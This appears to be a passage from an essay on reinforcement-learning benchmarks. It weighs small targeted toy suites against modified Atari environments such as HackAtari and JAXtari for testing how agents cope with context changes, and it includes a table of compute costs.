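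The opposing case is that a game made for entertainment makes a poor test. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) offers a collection of small experiments that each test a core capability. *Towards Creating a Standardized Collection of Simple and Targeted Experiments* (2021) lists two of the suite's design rules. An experiment should be targeted, so that performance depends on a single issue, and simple, so that nothing else confuses the result. Rajan and colleagues add that complex environments can reward lucky agents and combine many difficulties that researchers can't test separately.

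Lessons from toy tasks may not carry over to larger ones, but Rajan and colleagues found a case where one did. In a toy task of moving an object to a target, performance depended strongly on how long each time step lasted. They then tuned the time step for larger simulated robots and in some cases doubled the score. However, the time step is a property of the environment that a designer can adjust, and nobody has shown similar transfer for a method of handling context changes.

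The number of runs is another reason to use small tests. The design above has seven versions, each with a matched control. With ten runs of each version and each control, one algorithm needs 7 × 2 × 10 = 140 runs.

| Platform and algorithm | One run | 140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MDP Playground, DQN on one laptop core | 35 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| JAXtari, PPO from pixels on one graphics processor | Under 1 hour | Under 6 days |
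| ALE, DQN, as timed by Rajan and colleagues | 4 processor-days | 560 processor-days |
| Continual World, 20 tasks on an eight-core machine | About 100 hours | About 580 days |
| AgarCL, SAC on the full game | More than 7 days | More than 980 days |

The runs differ in length and hardware, so only their rough sizes are comparable. But no university group will wait 580 days to find out whether a warning helps, and if a suite takes this long, researchers will be tempted to go back to three runs and no controls.

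JAXtari, in the second row, is a compromise between extending the ALE and replacing it. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. HackAtari, an earlier project that several of the same researchers worked on, can change only what a game keeps in its memory. In JAXtari the rules are ordinary source code, so a researcher can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which the original game never stores in memory, or turn a bonus into a penalty.

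The bonus that becomes a penalty could make a good test of hidden, abrupt change. If fruit switched from good to bad at a random step but looked the same, no fixed way of treating fruit would suit both contexts. A version in which the fruit never switches would be the control, and one in which it changes colour when it switches would reveal the context. The published experiments instead train agents on the unmodified game and then test them on a modified one with frozen weights, as in HackAtari. The recommended scores are the performance before and after the modification, and the difference between them.

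The rewritten games also lose some of the ALE's advantages. Delfosse and colleagues aimed for equivalent learning problems, not identical games, and they note that agents don't transfer directly between independently built simulators. To check equivalence, they compared the code with the original manuals, had people play both versions side by side, and trained PPO on 15 games in each. The learning curves were similar and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude. But a test with one algorithm and three seeds per game can't show that algorithms rank in the same order on both versions, so a decade of published ALE scores doesn't carry over to the rewritten games.

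If an extension becomes popular, agents may be fitted to its variants, a risk already noted for HackAtari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that an agent which trains only on the original game and still handles enough variants has probably learned the intended task. That holds only if the agent's designers never used the variants to choose between methods, which is hard to guarantee when the variants are public. An organiser could keep some variants private and replace them regularly, which is much easier when a variant takes a few lines of code. The organiser could also publish a specialist's score for each variant to put them on a common scale of difficulty, which HackAtari also lacks.

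Researchers can use both kinds of suite, but they should start with a toy task that has all the controls. It can quickly show whether an algorithm fails because of the change, the missing information or the rewards. They should then use the altered Atari game to check whether the explanation holds in an environment that wasn't designed to test it. If an algorithm passes the toy task but fails the game, researchers can add the game's other difficulties, such as images or sparse rewards, to the toy task until the algorithm fails there too.
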